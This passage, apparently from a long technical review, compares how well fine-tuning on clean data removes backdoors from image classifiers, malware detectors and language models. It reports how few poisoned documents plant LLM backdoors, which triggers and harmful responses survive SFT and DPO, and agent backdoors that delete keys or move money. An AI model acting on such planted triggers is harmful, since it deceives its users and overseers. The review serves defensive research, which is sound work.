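|---|---|---|---|---|
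| FT-SAM | 73.96% | 9.84% | 86.72% | 5.38% |
| NFT | 82.27% | 4.81% | 89.52% | 2.24% |
| NFT without the regulariser | 76.01% | 4.89% | 83.04% | 2.23% |
| NFT without MixUp | 82.00% | 11.50% | 89.32% | 9.19% |

As intended, the regulariser preserves more than six points of accuracy with little effect on the ASR, while MixUp mainly lowers the ASR. Even without MixUp, the method cuts the ASR from 99.30% to 11.50% using ten images, so the masks account for most of the backdoor removal on these three attacks.

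The FT-SAM row deserves some caution because its accuracy and ASR for Input-aware with 100 images are identical to the supplement's figures for a pruning method. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce exactly the same results.

A separate series on Input-aware shows where the accuracy comes back:

| Trusted images | Per class | Accuracy after NFT | ASR after NFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 83.10% | 6.91% |
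| 50 | 5 | 89.90% | 3.74% |
| 100 | 10 | 90.08% | 1.61% |
| 250 | 25 | 90.84% | 1.45% |
| 500 | 50 | 90.81% | 1.37% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 50 images. With only one image per class, the model's accuracy drops from 92.52% to 83.10%, which more than doubles its error rate, so most owners would probably want five per class if they could find them.

Backdoors are harder to remove on larger datasets. With one image per class and a Trojan backdoor, NFT left an attack success rate of 7.31% on the road signs, 11.26% on Tiny ImageNet and 14.65% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 10 or 11 points on each.

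These results also may not carry over to backdoors that are harder to remove. In the same paper, plain fine-tuning on 500 images reduced Blended to 4.81%, although it had barely weakened that backdoor in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The backdoors in Karim and colleagues' models were evidently easy to remove, as they were in the group's 2023 paper. The CIFAR-10 tests also used poisoning rates of 10% or more, so they don't show whether ten images would be enough for a lightly poisoned model.

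### Held-out and reused training data

The experiments so far drew their trusted images from the same dataset as the training images. Min et al. and Karim et al. set the trusted images aside before training. A company that outsources its training can do the same by withholding a few per cent of its data from the trainer. This is the cleanest source, because the data resembles the inputs the model will receive in use and the trainer had no chance to alter it.

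Someone who didn't set data aside before training may have to reuse training examples. Zhu and colleagues did this and suspected that their repairs were slower because the network had already seen the images. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024, not the Nguyen and Tran of WaNet) tests reuse more directly, on networks that classify software as benign or malicious. The attacker adds a pattern of feature values to benign programs in the training data, and malware with the same pattern then passes as benign. ASR here is the share of such malware that is classified as benign.

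The experiments used two datasets and an existing attack for each. The AndroZoo sample has 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 are malware from 400 families, and the attacker protects a single family. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training examples of Windows programs, half of them malicious, and the attacker protects any malware that contains the pattern.

Their repair, also called PBP, goes well beyond plain fine-tuning:

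1. Train a fresh network on the trusted data, with an extra loss that makes the mean and variance of each layer's activity match the values stored in the backdoored model. Those stored values reflect the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones.
2. In each layer, mark the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients as suspects.
3. Add random noise to the backdoored model's weights.
4. Fine-tune that model on the trusted data, alternating ordinary steps with steps that reverse the gradient for the suspects.

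Nguyen and colleagues tested reuse by keeping the trusted set the same size and varying the share taken from the training data from none to all. On AndroZoo, the ASR was 0.89% with no overlap and 0.03% at every other level. On EMBER, it ranged from 12.86% to 17.58% and was highest with no overlap. Accuracy varied by up to about two points on AndroZoo, without a clear trend. Reuse therefore did not harm PBP. This is less certain for plain fine-tuning, because unseen images sometimes helped it against Blended.

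The bigger danger of reusing training data is that the sample may include poisoned images. At a 1% poisoning rate, a random draw of 2,500 training images contains about 25 poisoned ones. A draw of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no poisoned images, and one person can check 50 images in a few minutes. Methods that need little data are therefore useful even to a defender with plenty of untrusted data.

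### Class balance and variety

The malware experiments also show what happens when the trusted set doesn't look like the training data. Nguyen and colleagues changed the ratio of malware to benign apps in a trusted set of fixed size. These are the results for PBP on AndroZoo, where the training data had roughly one malicious app for every eleven benign ones:

| Malware per benign app | Accuracy | ASR |
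|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.12% | 49.15% |
| 0.04 | 96.92% | 0.14% |
| 0.08 | 96.86% | 0.89% |
| 0.12 | 97.53% | 0.00% |
| 0.15 | 97.26% | 0.07% |

The trusted set held nearly 10,000 apps, so it included about 100 examples of malware in the first row and about 380 in the second. PBP started to work somewhere between those two amounts. On EMBER, whose classes are equal in size, a trusted set with one malicious program for every ten benign ones lowered accuracy from 98.99% to 83.21% and left an ASR of 35.02%. With a balanced set, accuracy was 96.41% and the ASR was 17.58%.

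Variety within a class matters too, up to a point. The AndroZoo training data contained 323 malware families. With three of them in the trusted set, the ASR after PBP was 100%. With about 30, it was 0.62%, and adding more helped little. Nguyen and colleagues made the smaller sets by deleting whole families, which also removes examples, so some of the failure with three families may come from having too few malware examples.

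FST did much worse here than on images. The table gives its ASR on AndroZoo with trusted sets of 1% (983 apps), 5% and 10%:

| Poisoning rate | 1% trusted | 5% trusted | 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 51.98% | 91.09% | 81.12% |
| 1% | 88.37% | 99.93% | 98.76% |
| 2% | 69.45% | 0.31% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 100.00% | 95.72% | 1.90% |

With 10% of the data, FST removed only the two heavier of the four backdoors. With 983 apps, it removed none, although 50 images had been enough on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues also ran FST on twelve CIFAR-10 models with a ResNet-18, and the highest ASR afterwards was 11.19%, so a faulty implementation is not the obvious explanation. The networks, features and attacks all differ between the two fields, so a sample size that works for small photographs may not work for other kinds of data.

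PBP kept the ASR at 4% or less with the same 983 apps, but its accuracy is less impressive than it looks. With the lightest poisoning, accuracy fell from 98.53% to 91.29%. About 90% of the apps are benign, so a program that called everything benign would score nearly as well. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the repaired model flags more benign software as malware. If that accounts for the whole loss, the model wrongly flags about one extra benign app in twelve. Flagging more software also lowers the ASR, even if the backdoor remains.

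On EMBER, a model trained without any poison already lets through 70.19% of malware with the attacker's pattern, because the attacker builds the pattern from features typical of benign software. Even a perfect repair would therefore only have returned the attack success rate to about 70%. FST and plain fine-tuning still failed, leaving it above 99%.

### Filtering the poisoned training set

Some defenders have the whole training set but no part of it that they trust. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, a different group from the Xu and colleagues of 2026, let the backdoored model choose its own trusted data. Their method has three stages:

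1. Compute a loss for every training image and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in all.
2. Put an upper limit on the activity of each neuron. The limits are as low as possible without changing the model's outputs much on the chosen images.
3. Train only the classifier head on the chosen images. An extra loss rewards the model for giving the same answer when an image is flipped or its brightness or contrast changes.

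The first stage uses symmetric cross-entropy, which is less sensitive to wrong labels than ordinary cross-entropy. It averages the ordinary loss with a version that swaps the label and the prediction. The second stage relies on triggers causing unusually high activity, which its limits cut off.

Xu and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet at 5% and 10% poisoning. These are the averages over the six models for each dataset:

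| Stage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ASR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.27% | 96.55% | 69.94% | 92.23% |
| After limiting activity | 84.71% | 18.64% | 64.57% | 0.27% |
| After training the head | 84.20% | 8.07% | 58.07% | 0.20% |

PAD-FT removes most of each backdoor without any outside data, but accuracy falls by eight points on CIFAR-10 and twelve on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the last stage lowers accuracy by more than six points and does almost nothing against the backdoors, because limiting the activity had already suppressed them. With 25 images per class, the head probably overfits.

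One comparison shows the benefit of a trusted set. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both started with a BadNets model that had 91.82% accuracy and a 93.79% attack success rate (ASR). FT-SAM, using 2,500 trusted images, reached 92.21% accuracy and a 1.63% ASR. PAD-FT, which filters its own data instead of using a trusted set, reached 85.34% accuracy and a 6.62% ASR. PAD-FT lost most of that accuracy when it limited the network's activations, so a better filter alone wouldn't recover it.

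The filter's premise is questionable. A low loss shows that the model's prediction matches the label, but an ASR of 94% means that a backdoored model's predictions usually match the poisoned labels too. Many poisoned images should therefore have a very low loss, and some could have among the lowest in the target class.

PAD-FT limits the poison in its chosen data by taking the same number of images from every class. If the attack has one target label, all the poisoned images carry that label, so at most 250 of the 2,500 chosen images (10%) can be poisoned on CIFAR-10, and at most 25 (1%) on CIFAR-100. An attack that relabels poisoned images from each class as the next class would remove this protection, because every class would contain poison.

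### Data from elsewhere

A defender with no access to the original kind of data might use another dataset or generate examples. Some experiments described earlier suggest that clean data can weaken a backdoor without matching the original. Li and colleagues removed backdoors with images whose colours differed from those in the training data. Sha and colleagues weakened CIFAR-100 backdoors by training on CIFAR-10, although they also replaced the task. Two different sets of clean recordings worked on Whisper-medium.

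Keeping accuracy is likely to be harder. The ordinary loss trains the model to do well on whatever data the defender supplies, so accuracy can fall when that data differs from the original training data. In the malware experiments, changing only the proportion of the two EMBER classes lowered PBP's accuracy by more than 13 points.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest enlarging a trusted set of malware by mutating existing examples, for instance by inserting junk code or altering file headers, but they don't measure how well this works. MixUp images are the closest thing to generated data in these experiments, and they helped. But altering images more heavily can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. When Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with RandAugment, which applied four random distortions to each image, the accuracy of a BadNets model fell from 91.96% to 61.96%, and the ASR was still 35.35%.

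A generator trained on the poisoned dataset might reproduce the trigger together with the attacker's label. A sensible comparison would fine-tune copies of the same backdoored model on equal numbers of held-out, reused, foreign or generated images, and repeat this at several poisoning rates. It should report accuracy on the original kind of data, because the model could remain accurate on generated images while getting worse at its intended task.

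### Poison in the trusted set

Suppose the trusted set contains a few poisoned images with the attacker's labels. While the backdoor works, the model predicts those labels, so the images' loss is close to zero and they have almost no influence on fine-tuning. As the repair weakens the backdoor, their loss rises and their gradients push the model to relearn the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. In the toy model, these images produce a gradient on v, which clean images never do, and it works against the repair.

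How much poison a repair can tolerate depends partly on how much loss it accepts. D3, for example, lets the average loss on trusted images rise to 0.1 before it pushes back. If the clean images have no loss, the poisoned ones can use up the whole allowance:

| Poisoned share of the trusted set | Loss allowed on each poisoned image | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.005% |
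| 5% | 2 | 14% |
| 10% | 1 | 37% |

On this estimate, D3's allowance would let the model forget the trigger completely at 1% contamination. At 10%, the attacker's label could still be the most probable one. Plain fine-tuning has no such allowance, so as soon as the model starts to unlearn a poisoned image's label, training on that image reinforces the label again.

There is little measured evidence for this arithmetic. Xu and colleagues varied the number of images that PAD-FT selects from 1,000 to 6,000 on a BadNets model with 10% poisoning. The ASR fell and then rose, and it was 10.96% with 4,000 images. They suspect that the larger selections included more poisoned images, but they didn't count them. Nguyen and colleagues assume a clean set and leave contamination to future work. A direct test would add known numbers of poisoned images to the trusted set and repeat a standard repair.

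Fine-tuning data can be contaminated without an attacker. PBP's results on AndroZoo varied between runs with different samples of apps, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some benign apps happen to share features with the trigger. Because these apps are labeled "benign", fine-tuning on them can reinforce the backdoor. This is their interpretation, which they did not measure separately, but the same problem would affect any trigger built from common features.

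The label determines whether a triggered example does harm. A photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it preserves the backdoor if it is labelled "speed limit", but helps remove it if it is labelled "stop", because the repair otherwise lacks triggered images with correct labels. Relabelling every example by hand can therefore make some of the attacker's poisoned examples useful for the repair, even if the person relabelling them can't see the trigger. This doesn't help against SIG or the label-consistent attack, whose poisoned examples are already correctly labelled.

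### Assembling a trusted set

For a small image classifier, the evidence supports a procedure like this one:

1. List the classes, and the varieties within each class that matter in use. Aim for 100 examples or more per class. With 25 to 50, a loss of two to four points of accuracy is likely, judging by FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With one, expect to lose about ten.
2. Collect the examples from a source that neither the trainer nor the data's contributors could influence. Data set aside before training is best, and freshly collected data comes next. Reuse training data only when neither is available.
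3. Ask somebody to label every example without seeing its existing label. Look closely at any example where the two disagree.
4. Keep the classes in roughly the proportions that the model will meet, but set a minimum for rare ones. PBP failed with about 100 examples of malware among nearly 10,000 apps.
5. Divide the set at random within each class, and keep one part away from the repair to check accuracy. This part may need to be the larger one. With 500 images and an accuracy near 92%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 2.4 points either way, which would hide the cost of many repairs. With 2,500 images, the margin is about 1.1 points. Testing the old and new models on the same images narrows it further.
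6. Repeat the repair with a different random division. If the accuracy changes a lot, the trusted set is too small or too uneven.
7. Look at the held-out images that the old model labelled correctly and the repaired one doesn't. Most will be ordinary casualties of the repair. If many of them carry the same label and look as if they belong to other classes, the trusted set probably contains poison.

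## Clean instruction tuning and safety training of language models

Chatbot developers train on clean data as a routine part of building the model, whereas the owner of an image classifier has to decide to do so as a repair. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from an enormous collection of documents. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers teaches it to follow them, and preference training then teaches it which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. If this standard training removed backdoors, most developers wouldn't need a separate repair.

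Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor from a language model, because the clean data may have little in common with the poison. In most earlier experiments, the clean images came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. But the developer of the model that recommends one investment fund whenever a question contains "since the harbour froze" might fine-tune it on recipes, essays and computer code, with few questions about savings and none with that phrase.

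Open-ended outputs also make the ASR harder to define. Some researchers search the answers for keywords, and others have a person or another model judge them. A nonsensical answer may count as a failed attack, even though the trigger still controls what the model does.

### What SFT and DPO push against

SFT uses the ordinary loss. For a prompt with a desired answer,

SFT loss = −log P(desired answer | prompt)

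Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a prompt with two answers, one preferred to the other:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [rise in log P(preferred) − rise in log P(rejected)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and both rises are relative to the model at the start of DPO. A common β is 0.1.

The difference between SFT and DPO matters for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. SFT has almost no effect on a refusal that the model already gives with near certainty. DPO still affects it, because DPO rewards a change from the starting model, even if that model already refused reliably.

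Take the earlier toy model, with a lead of 5 and a trigger weight of 8, and let its two labels be "refuse" and "comply". The lead is then log P(refuse) − log P(comply). The table gives the gradient on the lead from a clean example that favours refusal:

| Lead without trigger | Lead with trigger | Gradient from SFT | Gradient from DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 0.0067 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.043 |
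| 15 | 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.027 |
| 27 | 19 | Almost 0 | 0.010 |

By the time the lead passes 8, SFT barely increases it any further, while DPO still increases it almost as strongly as before. But the trigger still subtracts 8 from the lead, so the backdoor would work again if later training brought the lead below 8.

The comparison assumes that clean and triggered prompts share the weights that produce the lead, and that the rejected answers resemble the attacker's response. A preference set whose rejected answers are all fluent English would not have this effect on a backdoor that produces random characters.

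### Poison in the pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) followed backdoors through the whole training sequence. (This is not the Zhang group that measured gradient angles.) They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poison, in the form of invented chats in which the user's message ended with a trigger.

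Every model then went through SFT on OpenAssistant, a set of helpful conversations, and on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that covers harmful requests. DPO on the same two sets followed. The outcome depended on what the trigger was supposed to do:

| Response to the trigger | How the group measured it | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Perplexity above 100 | On up to 100% of prompts |
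| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Share of the prompt repeated | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | A safety classifier | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that another model assigns to an average token, so a perplexity above 100 means that the typical token had a probability below 1%. When the trigger was absent, perplexity did not distinguish the gibberish models from clean ones.

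The group then lowered the poisoning rate of the gibberish backdoor by a factor of ten at a time. The backdoor clearly survived SFT and DPO at a rate of 0.001%, or one million of 100 billion tokens. At 0.0001%, its survival was no longer clear.

The attack's failure on harmful requests is limited evidence that safety training removes backdoors. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the poisoned models behaved very differently from clean ones and often produced incoherent text, so the trigger still had an effect, though not the one the attacker wanted. It is also unclear how well this backdoor worked before SFT. A model that has only been through pretraining can't hold a proper conversation, so Zhang and colleagues give examples from that stage but no success rates for most attacks. They suggest that their models, which saw about 5% of the full pretraining data, may have been too weak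 to learn coherent harmful answers. Safety training may have overwritten either a working backdoor or one that the models had only partly learned.

Continued pretraining on clean text weakens backdoors slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% when they resumed clean pretraining, and it declined gradually over at least 1,700 steps (more than 3.5 billion tokens, at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step).

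It also declined unevenly. Souly and colleagues made three such backdoors, which differed only in how densely and how often poisoned data appeared in the training batches. All three worked almost perfectly at first. One then weakened faster than another but was stronger than it after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from three cases, but the crossing shows that a developer can't tell how long a backdoor will last from its initial ASR or early rate of decline.

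In a related run, they inserted five batches containing only poisoned examples near the end of pretraining, then completed the original schedule on clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each doubling of those steps removed about the same number of percentage points, and each further point took more steps to remove than the last.

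Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. A developer searching for a backdoor by trying odd phrases would therefore have had a better chance of finding it before the clean training.

In their largest experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents through the pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. As few as 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the poison was mixed with more than 20 times as much clean data for the largest model as for the smallest.

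The group did not put those models through SFT or DPO. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens of poison, which is between the 100,000 that may not have been enough for an attack to survive in Zhang and colleagues' models and the million that clearly were. The two groups wrote their poison differently, so the comparison can't establish whether such a small attack would survive in a finished chatbot.

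### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also tried a stand-in for safety training on the language-switching backdoor. They treated German answers as the harmful behaviour and wrote 2,000 examples of good behaviour, each a German question with an English answer.

The experiments started with two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one with 90 poisoned examples among its 10,000 fine-tuning examples and the other with 180. Fine-tuning on 50 to 100 of the new examples cut the attack success rate (ASR) sharply. With 100 or more, the ASR stayed below 30% but didn't reach zero. In Pythia-6.9B, whose backdoor came from pretraining, fine-tuning on the full set of 2,000 examples brought the ASR almost to zero. The result was the same whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

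So few examples had such a large effect that their content matters. Souly and colleagues describe them as German questions with English answers and mention no trigger in them. The examples therefore train the model against answering in German rather than against the link between the trigger and German answers. A model can fit them by never answering in German, which would also stop it from doing so when the trigger appears.

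A real chatbot repaired this way might no longer answer German speakers in German. The study's measure of clean accuracy would not detect this, because it only checks that the model keeps to English when the trigger is absent. A useful follow-up would teach the repaired model to answer German questions in German again and then test the trigger. If the trigger works, the repair never removed the link between the trigger and German.

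Fine-tuning on enough clean data can also weaken a backdoor, even when the data doesn't train the model against the backdoor's response. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 examples. (At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps; the paper gives 32,000, which looks like an error.) This is consistent with the results for Zhan and colleagues' coding models.

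Ordinary backdoors fared unevenly in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger made of rare tokens produced a refusal to answer. Fine-tuning on clean reviews from the same dataset gave these results:

| Model | Tokens in the trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 100% | 70% |
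| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 46% | 0% |

The difference in how well the backdoors survived could be due to model size, trigger length or initial backdoor strength, because the smallest model also had the shortest trigger and the strongest backdoor to begin with. The paper also shows that attackers who optimise a backdoor for persistence can keep its ASR at 99% or more through this clean-up and further training on other tasks.

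### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

The clearest success for ordinary safety training comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT and then ran clean preference training on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games," and was meant to make the model comply with a harmful request.

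The supervised fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost every harmful request without the trigger.

Clean DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF then left an ASR near zero in all four models. For the smallest model, the ASR after DPO was still 0% even when the group raised the poisoning rate to 4% of the refusals. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) had much the same effect. In this form of reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on preference pairs scores the language model's answers.

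A nonsensical answer counted as a failed attack here too, so the ASR alone couldn't rule out the kind of breakdown that Zhang and colleagues saw. But the group also found that a clean reward model gave similar scores to answers to prompts with and without the trigger, which would be unlikely if triggered prompts still produced nonsense.

Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because what remained of it made the models easier to poison again later. The toy model predicts this for DPO, since training on the preference pairs widens the lead of refusal over compliance on every harmful request but leaves the trigger's own contribution unchanged. PPO's final stage uses no rejected answers, so its success must have another explanation, perhaps that it also rewards stronger refusals.

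The group didn't run SFT on the preferred answers alone for the same number of steps, so its results can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the data. Someone who already has these models could easily run that comparison.

### Clean fine-tuning as a baseline

Researchers who propose a new defence usually compare it with a short round of clean SFT. Many take their attacks from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that covers six language models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It plants most of its data-poisoning backdoors with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

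In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (October 2026), Kim, Lampos and Drayson used two behaviours from that benchmark, an insult and a refusal of harmless requests, and added a third, which inserts a fixed secret key into computer code. The made-up word "BadMagic" triggered one version of each behaviour, and a line giving the current year at the start of the prompt triggered the other.

Their clean SFT used 100 general instructions with good answers from a public set called Alpaca. They went through these five times, or about 60 steps, at the same learning rate that had planted the backdoors. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after:

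| Response and trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, made-up word | 100 → 22.5 | 100 → 3.5 |
| Insult, year | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Refusal, made-up word | 100 → 100 | 97.5 → 92 |
| Refusal, year | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99.5 |
| Key in code, made-up word | 98.5 → 98 | 99 → 98.5 |
| Key in code, year | 98.5 → 95 | 99 → 99 |
| **Average** | **99.5 → 69.25** | **99.1 → 65.42** |

As with the image attacks, no single model's result was close to the average. Clean SFT almost completely removed three of the four insult backdoors and had almost no effect on the other two kinds of backdoor.

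The training changed the models even when it failed to remove their backdoors. Clean SFT left the backdoor in the first Gemma refusal model, yet on prompts without the trigger it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by 0.36 nats per token (nats measure the difference between probability distributions). Editing the weights directly, with the trigger known and no training, removed that backdoor with a shift of 0.008.

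Kim and colleagues also tried inserting the trigger into the same 100 prompts while keeping the good answers. This cut the ASR of all four refusal backdoors to 0.5%, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. The code backdoors respond only when the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. Planting them had already trained the models on triggered prompts about other subjects with normal answers, so adding the trigger to general instructions had little effect. Clean examples have to match the full condition that sets off the backdoor, and a defender may know only part of it.

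The table may not be a fair ranking of how easily behaviours can be removed, because Kim and colleagues trained the insult and the refusal differently. They planted the insult with 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. For the refusal, they used 3,000 examples, showed each one twice and included many that taught the model when not to respond. The insult may have been easier to remove because the model was trained on it less, or because that training defined the trigger less precisely.

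CROW, another defence in the comparison, fine-tunes on the same 100 examples with an added penalty that keeps the model's internal activity consistent from layer to layer. Its average ASR was 5% on Gemma but 63.25% on Qwen. It also lowered the Gemma models' scores on general tests by 14.8% of their original values.

Plain clean SFT slightly raised average test scores, but it made the two Gemma models with code backdoors less safe. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 23% to 38% in one and 35% in the other, and the backdoors still worked.

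Other clean data can do more damage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model explained its answers instead of choosing a letter. It also refused 29% of harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, up from 6%.

### Why some backdoors survive

These experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but setting them side by side rules out some simple explanations. The third column records whether the clean data trained against the kind of response that the attacker wanted:

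| Backdoor and where it entered | Clean training | Against the response? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining | SFT and DPO | No | Survived |
| Repeating the prompt, pretraining | SFT and DPO | No | Survived |
| Harmful compliance, pretraining | SFT and DPO | Yes | No measurable compliance |
| German, pretraining | More pretraining | No | Slow decline |
| German, pretraining or SFT | Up to 2,000 German questions answered in English | Yes | Near zero, or below 30% |
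| Harmful compliance, SFT | DPO or PPO on harmlessness data | Yes | Near zero |
| Harmful compliance, SFT | 100,000 harmless examples | No | Near zero |
| Refusal or key in code, SFT | 100 general examples | Barely | Survived |
| Insult, SFT | 100 general examples | Barely | Mostly removed |

The type of behaviour may explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning, but its simplicity doesn't consistently predict which ones do. In Zhang and colleagues' models, gibberish survived and harmful answers did not, which fits the idea that simple responses last, since gibberish ignores the question and a harmful answer has to address it. But repeating the prompt also survived, even though that response depends on what the prompt contains. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the insult and the refusal were both fixed sentences, yet only the refusal survived. Refusals don't always survive either, since fine-tuning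 on clean film reviews nearly eliminated one in two of three models.

Zhang and colleagues' three backdoors all came from pretraining, so the stage at which a backdoor enters can't explain the split among them either. The language-switching backdoor comes closest to a test across stages. It weakened quickly whether it was planted in pretraining or in fine-tuning, although the two cases used different models and training methods. The stage may still affect how widely a backdoor spreads through the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5-turbo changes relatively few weights, which could make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

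Evidence on model size is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found some backdoors survive safety training, particularly in larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only the prompt-repeating backdoor grew stronger with size, and clean DPO worked equally well on all of Sanderson and colleagues' models. But none of those models had more than 8 billion parameters, and today's leading chatbots are probably far larger, so model size is the explanation these experiments are least able to rule out.

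Overlap between the clean data and the attacker's response best fits these results. Whenever the clean data trained directly against that response, the ASR fell a long way. The overlap that matters is in the responses rather than the prompts. Zhang and colleagues took the questions for their prompt-repeating poison from OpenAssistant, which also supplied SFT data. The models could therefore be trained on the same kinds of question with proper answers, but the backdoor survived.

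The reason may be the vanishing gradient described earlier, since a model that repeats the prompt only when the trigger is present already behaves correctly on clean questions. Harmful requests differ because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a pretrained model is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text, with or without the trigger. Safety data must therefore change this behavior even on harmful prompts without the trigger, and the change can carry over to prompts with it.

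Overlap explains only part of the results, because two rows of the table don't fit. In one, harmless examples removed a backdoor for harmful compliance, though it took 100,000 of them, and in the other, 100 general examples were enough to remove the insult. The amount of clean training and the strength of the backdoor clearly matter too. Zhan and colleagues found that their strongest backdoors outlasted the weaker ones. Training against the response seems to weaken the backdoor faster, perhaps far faster, but nobody has measured the difference using the same model and backdoor.

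Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models would be good for measuring the effect of overlap. Their preference data presumably contained few random strings among the rejected answers. Somebody could add a few hundred pairs without the trigger in which the rejected answer is gibberish, then repeat DPO for the same number of steps. If overlap is the main reason for the split, the gibberish backdoor should then fail too. If the backdoor survives, the gibberish behaviour itself is probably harder to remove.

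A developer could use the same approach without knowing any trigger, by listing responses the model should never give and adding them as rejected answers. This would work only for responses somebody thought of in advance. For the savings model, the list would have to include unprompted recommendations of one particular fund.

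## Planting and unlearning a known trigger to reach an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't write training examples that contain it, but they can invent another trigger, teach the model to obey it, and then teach the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. For the savings model, the defender might pair the phrase "beside the copper gate" with the response "No comment today", without learning about the frozen harbour.

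### The procedure

1. Choose a trigger and a response, preferably a harmless one.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on examples that pair the two, mixed with ordinary examples so that the response stays tied to the trigger.
3. Check that the new trigger works.
4. Fine-tune again on prompts that contain the new trigger, this time with normal answers.
5. Check that the new trigger has stopped working.

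SFT and DPO on clean data use only prompts without a trigger. An extension of the earlier toy model shows why that matters. Suppose that the attacker's trigger A and the defender's trigger B lead to the same response through a shared weight v:

score = w·x + v × (a·t_A + b·t_B)

Here a and b measure how strongly the model detects the unknown trigger and the defender's trigger, respectively, and v sets how strongly detection affects its behavior. As before, clean data give these weights no gradient. On a prompt with the defender's trigger, v gets a gradient proportional to b, and b gets one proportional to v, but a still gets none.

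Whether the repair carries over depends on which weight gives way. With small steps, v² − b² stays constant, so the smaller of the two reaches zero first. These are the results once B has no effect:

| Starting weights | v after unlearning | b after unlearning | What A adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 4, v = 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 8 → 0 |
| a = b = 2, v = 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 8 → 6.9 |

In the second row, the model has only stopped detecting B. A still works if the correct answer leads by 5. The defender's own test gives equally good results in both cases.

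### What planting does to the original backdoor

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tracked the original backdoors while planting and then unlearning a known one. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that calls tools in simulated daily-life, office and banking tasks. The triggers were a location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The responses included deleting login keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The defender never reused the attacker's trigger or response.

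They ran 115 valid pairs of backdoors, with these outcomes after the planting step:

| Outcome | Runs | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Original attack succeeds less than 5% of the time |
| Redirected | 19 | Attack succeeds at most 5% of the time, but the model still recognises the trigger in at least half of cases |
| Weakened | 10 | Anything in between |
| Persisted | 15 | Attack succeeds at least half the time |
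| Defender's backdoor didn't take hold | 15 | Not counted |

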